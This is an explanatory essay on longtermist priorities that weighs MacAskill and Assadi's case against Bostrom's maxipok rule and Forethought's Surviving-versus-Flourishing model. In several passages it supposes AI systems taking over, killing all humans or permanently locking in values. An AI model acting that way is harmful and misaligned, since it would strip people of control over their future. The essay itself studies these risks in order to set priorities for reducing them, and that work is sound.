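MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the 5%, so the example shows that maxipok can go wrong but not how often it does. The formula also treats every catastrophe as worth nothing. If AI takes over despite our efforts, but earlier work makes the resulting future worth 5 instead of 0, neither part of the formula counts that benefit.

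### Dichotomy

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Suppose one project has an existential impact of 10 and no trajectory impact, while another has an existential impact of 3 and a trajectory impact of 7. The two tie for best overall with a total of 10, but the second achieves only 30% of the available existential impact, so this version of maxipok is false.

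Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and the other high, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move them outside those clusters. MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok follows from Dichotomy if we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

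This second condition has to be stricter than it sounds. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the same money could instead raise the value of every good future by one part in 10,000, it would do about ten times as much good, even though the good futures would still be almost equal in value. For donors and governments deciding where to spend their next dollar, Dichotomy supports maxipok only if good futures are extremely close in value, or if we can't influence which of them we get.

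### Would good societies converge?

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any society good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value might go on improving until it achieved 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the way a planet's gravity pulls in an object that comes close enough.

They reply by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or he might avoid hearing moral arguments that he knew would change his goals. A society without a dictator could also misunderstand morality, ignore it, or find that earlier decisions prevent it from acting on what it has learned. Evolutionary pressures are also unlikely to force all societies into one form, since future people will probably understand those pressures and could cooperate to resist them.

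A more sophisticated argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a woman gains ln(*x*) in utility from spending £*x* on herself and *y*/1,000,000 from spending £*y* on moral causes. An extra pound spent on herself is worth 1/*x* and an extra pound spent on moral causes is worth 1/1,000,000, so she will spend nothing on moral causes until she has spent a million pounds on herself. If she has a trillion, she will keep the million and give away the other 99.9999%. A very rich civilisation would likewise spend nearly all its resources on moral causes, even if its people cared about morality only weakly.

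But this argument shows only that the money goes to desires that don't diminish, which may not be good ones. Someone might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies as a hobby. Millions of people might each want to be the richest person alive, which no amount of wealth can satisfy. People with sincere moral aims can also be wrong about morality and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

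### Does value have an upper limit?

Dichotomy might also be true if even a modestly good future were close to the best possible. If value rises with total welfare but can never pass some limit, a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like on an Earth whose environment has recovered, might already be near that limit. This fits most people's intuitions, since few of us would give up such a society for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however good.

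In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill said that he also finds it problematic to give up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble with a 10% chance of a similar utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected welfare. Mogensen added that the axioms of expected utility theory, when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require value to have a limit.

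MacAskill and Assadi point out that the limit would have to be in a fairly narrow range. The limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that our own world isn't close already, because otherwise we would gain little by surviving.

Tarsney and Thomas argued that the average view behaves much like the total view if the universe already contains a very large population. MacAskill and Assadi say the same of views on which value has an upper limit, because a curve is almost straight over small changes. Whether this works depends on the curve. Suppose a thousand utopias already exist elsewhere, and let *x* be total welfare, measured in utopias. If value is *x*/(1 + *x*), adding a second utopia is worth 99.8% as much as adding the first, so the argument works. If value follows the tanh function, MacAskill and Assadi's example of a curve with a limit,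 the second is worth only about 14% as much as the first, even if far more than a thousand utopias already exist.

Their strongest reply concerns suffering. If a future contains a huge number of people living long lives of excruciating pain, making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, so badness has no comparable limit. Bad futures could then vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one less bad might be the best thing we could do. Survival itself might also be bad in expectation. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gives that outcome a probability above one in 10²² would have to think extinction is better, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

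The unlimited view still has problems, but MacAskill said in the symposium that views on which extra value diminishes are also "really problematic", and that he had no theory he was excited about.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could be true without convergence or a limit if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium is whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did. They think Dichotomy would hold in this way only if the other valuable uses of resources were, on average, less than a thousandth as good as those close to the best.

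We need to know how the best uses compare with the likely ones. Even if most possible uses are worthless, the likely ones may not be. Almost no way of arranging matter produces a working car, but a car factory will still probably make cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and there is some evidence that pleasure works similarly. Both findings could be right, since holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

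MacAskill and Assadi also ask us to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives and a ten-year period that starts with three days of the best possible experience and is neither good nor bad after that. Most people would probably choose the first, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine how good an experience could be. We would expect evolution to have made pain more intense than pleasure, since an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few minutes but cannot gain as much in the same time. Other kinds of minds might not have this limit on pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are so much better.

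### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, civilisation might devote only part of its resources to producing it. Different groups could settle different parts of space, and individuals could divide their own wealth between good and bad uses. The future could then be worth anything between zero and the maximum. If half of the resources go to people who use them perfectly and half to people who achieve almost nothing with them, the future is worth 50 out of 100. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, increasing the first group's share by one percentage point adds 0.8 to the expected value, while increasing the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one point adds 0.5.

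One commenter on the EA Forum objected that if a vast number of groups divide up space, their differences will average out, so nearly every surviving future will be worth about the same, which supports Dichotomy. But if a change before settlement made every group slightly more likely to use its resources well, the average would rise, and Dichotomy requires that nothing we do can have such an effect.

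MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be very uncertain about these questions. If we average a distribution that has two sharp peaks with one that is spread out, the result is not sharply divided. This helps their case, but it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose the best project for improving surviving futures achieves nothing if Dichotomy is true, and is *m* times as good as the best project for reducing existential risk if Dichotomy is false. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely should prefer the first project only if *m* is above 2. At 90%, *m* must be above 10.

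A defender of maxipok might say that the best futures are much better if Dichotomy is true, so that case should dominate our decisions even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi consider several ways of comparing value between moral theories, and some do make the best futures better if valorium exists. But suppose we give a 1% chance to a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, a 0.1% chance to one on which they are 100,000 times better, and a 0.01% chance to one on which they are ten billion times better. These theories contribute 10, 100 and one million to the expected value. The least likely theory contributes almost all of it, so the problem of fanaticism arises again in the choice of moral theory.

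### Does anything short of extinction last?

Maxipok could still be right if only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Someone might think that the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values all fade over millions of years, and that only extinction is permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a different rule, to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The difference matters most for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. If AI systems killed every human and then ran their own civilisation, it would still be human-originating. The goals it started with would also fade, if all such things fade. So the rule would not favour work on alignment, even though Ord lists alignment as the highest priority in his book on existential risk.

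The same question affected the EA Forum's debate week in March 2025. *Existential Choices Debate Week* gives the topic as whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of futures where we survive. The organisers used "our" to mean intelligent life from Earth, not just humans. One participant in the *Discussion thread* concluded that AI risk was almost entirely about the value of futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die.

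In the symposium held that week, estimates of the risk of extinction this century varied widely. Fin Moorhouse put it well below 1%, because he found it hard to think of an AI catastrophe that left no survivors, not even AIs. MacAskill estimated a 1% to 5% chance of passing a point of no return, for instance if most mammals die out and no technological species ever evolves again. But Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, put the risk at about 90% without an enforced worldwide ban on building superintelligence, because he didn't think our AI successors would count as life that matters morally. If he is right that they wouldn't matter, a rule that prioritizes survival strongly supports alignment after all.

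MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade over time. They think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. One possible route resembles the lasting AI regime that Greaves and MacAskill described, but AGI could enforce any constitution, not just a dictator's. It could keep its goals from drifting by checking them against stored originals, which no human institution can do.

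Their other mechanism is space settlement. A distant star system may be very difficult to attack, because targets are hard to hit across light years and defenders could create protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers want. If defence is that much easier than attack, whoever first claims a star system could hold it forever and preserve their values and form of government there.

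Earlier events could matter by influencing these later ones. For example, a dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to extend his rule by another twenty, then use AGI to make it permanent. Such chains of events make it more plausible that ordinary politics has long-term effects, but they also make those effects harder to predict, because each step has to succeed.

Mogensen's instinct was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. He also thought that extinction is permanent, and that survival will be nearly permanent too if we are living through a time of perils, whereas changes to values and institutions seem likely to fade unless there is a lock-in. The case for either kind of work therefore relies on a prediction about a stable state ahead, either an end to the danger or a lock-in of values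 and institutions.

### What AI becomes on this view

If MacAskill and Assadi are right, AI matters because it could make many different choices permanent. The table shows an extreme and a milder way that each of four choices from their list might go wrong. Under maxipok, only the extreme cases count.

| Choice | Extreme failure | Milder failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of the first AI systems to match human abilities | AI takes over and creates nothing of value | AI faithfully serves values that are slightly mistaken |
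| Who governs the world | One ruler controls everyone forever | Permanent institutions are more authoritarian than they need to be |
| Rights of digital minds | Vast numbers of them live in misery | They have decent lives, but far worse ones than they could have |
| Division of space | Groups that produce nothing of value take all of it | The groups that would use it best receive too small a share |

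The world government example has an equivalent in AI policy. Suppose there is a 10% risk of takeover if several countries and companies develop advanced AI, and that a single closely guarded government project would cut it to 5%. The project would also concentrate power, reducing the value of the future from 50 to 45 if no takeover happens. Its existential impact is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and its trajectory impact is 0.95 × −5 = −4.75, so the project does more harm than good, although maxipok favours it. If it reduced the value of the future only from 50 to 48, it would be worthwhile. Whether to support such a project therefore depends on how much it would reduce the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

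MacAskill and Assadi suggest either postponing irreversible decisions or improving them. Governments could agree to delay AGI, write expiry dates into treaties about digital rights and space, and temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and encourage moral debate, perhaps with help from AI, before anything becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Takeover is one of several such challenges.

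Delaying AGI would probably also give safety researchers more time, so proponents and critics of maxipok can often support the same policy. They disagree most clearly when safety requires concentrating power.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first in a series of essays released that August, compares the scale of two goals, surviving and flourishing. MacAskill defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, and Flourishing as the value of the future if we do avoid one, measured as a percentage of the best we could feasibly achieve. He puts Surviving close to 80% and Flourishing close to 10%, so the future's expected value is about 8% of the best feasible.

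Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Perfecting the futures in which we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all existential risk. In general, if *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, the ratio of the gain from perfecting those futures to the gain from guaranteeing survival is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)].

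| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfecting surviving futures ÷ gain from guaranteeing survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.08 |

The first four rows come from the essays. The last row covers the case where surviving civilisations end up close to the best possible outcome, as Bostrom suggested they might. Guaranteeing survival is then about twelve times more valuable, so the comparison depends on the same disagreement about convergence.

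The argument also depends on what counts as survival. The *Supplement* (2025) from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, sets out the model behind the essays. It defines a near-worthless future as one within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best future is 100%. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves a future worth 1%, and otherwise the future is worth 10%. If we round the 1% down to zero, Surviving is 80% and the ratio is 36. But 1% is above Forethought's threshold, so by its definition Surviving is 100% and preventing the takeover counts as work on Flourishing. On a broad reading of Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, a civilisation permanently stuck at 10% of what it could have achieved might count as one, and making it better would then fall under maxipok.

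Forethought says that it doesn't want to win the argument by reclassifying work against takeover. Its more substantive point is that people who prevent catastrophes are probably living in badly run worlds. Suppose half of possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, and half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. If we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is badly run. The future we save is then worth 1.9% of the best on average, compared with the 10% we would have expected beforehand. The argument depends on risk and bad government being this closely correlated, which is plausible for wars but less clear for AI. Forethought mentions that AI might be different if computers can do much more with the same hardware than we think, because takeover would be more likely but a good future would also be better.

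How much would be lost in human extinction also depends on what would follow it. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that other animals would eventually develop a civilisation if only humans died out. If that civilisation were about as good as ours, a pandemic that killed every human might destroy less than half of the value of the future. Mogensen doubts that another species would develop a technological culture like ours. If he is right, an engineered pandemic is among the most important dangers.

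### A rule of thumb, and an alternative to it

The comparison treats maxipok as a claim that could be false, but Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar objection in his EA Forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He says that a rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, and that we should judge it by how often it helps compared with other rules people might follow. MacAskill and Assadi show that some excellent actions do little to reduce existential risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks that to persuade someone to abandon maxipok, they would also need to show that looking for such actions works better in practice.

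Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker version of Dichotomy. Most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse might reduce its value by more than 90%, which would make them existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then still be a good guide, despite exceptions such as a universe divided equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one. Preventing a lock-in that destroys 95% of the future's value does as much good as preventing nineteen that each destroy 5%, so the milder ones would have to be far more common or easier to prevent to matter more. MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to think that milder lock-ins are possible, but they don't estimate how common they are.

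Another worry about trajectory changes is whose values they would promote. In the symposium, Tyler John described them as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a description he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own view. Few people object to preventing extinction, but any attempt to choose the values of the far future will meet opposition. MacAskill tries to avoid this by aiming for a state he calls viatopia, in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without deciding in advance what those are. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. An earlier forum post, *Beyond Maxipok*, proposed a similar target but presented it as a complement to Bostrom's rule. Viatopia is easier to agree on, but somebody still has to decide which institutions count as reflective,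 and that choice could become permanent.

### Can we improve the future deliberately?

MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his position, and says they are why he puts the two goals only "in the same ballpark". He also says that Forethought's staff disagree about whether the whole approach is "totally off-base".

The *Supplement* gives several reasons for doubt. A company can fund alignment research alone, but rules about digital minds or space usually need laws, and often international agreement. Some of the problems will arise only after AI has begun to advance very quickly, so work done now may be irrelevant or have unexpected consequences. AI systems will also be able to do much more of the work later. Forethought accepts that this often justifies a large discount. After a 90% discount, the 36-fold advantage in scale would still be 3.6-fold.

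Forethought's other estimates imply that work on Flourishing is much better than work on Surviving, rather than comparable. Forethought puts the scale of the Flourishing problem at about 100 times that of Surviving and thinks it is 10 to 100 times more neglected, for a combined advantage of 1,000 to 10,000 times. It also says that problems which seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100, which would still leave work on Flourishing at least ten times better. Either Forethought doesn't fully trust these estimates, which it calls rough, or it suspects that improving the future is even harder than it says.

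MacAskill's main reason for optimism is the history of work on AI takeover. He was once very sceptical of it, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate outside two small institutes. Years of research and new organisations made it practical. But researchers can test an alignment method on today's systems, whereas nobody will be able to check for a very long time whether a treaty on space resources has improved the next million years. Building the field may also take too long. Forethought says this kind of work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because otherwise the most important decisions may come before the research is ready.
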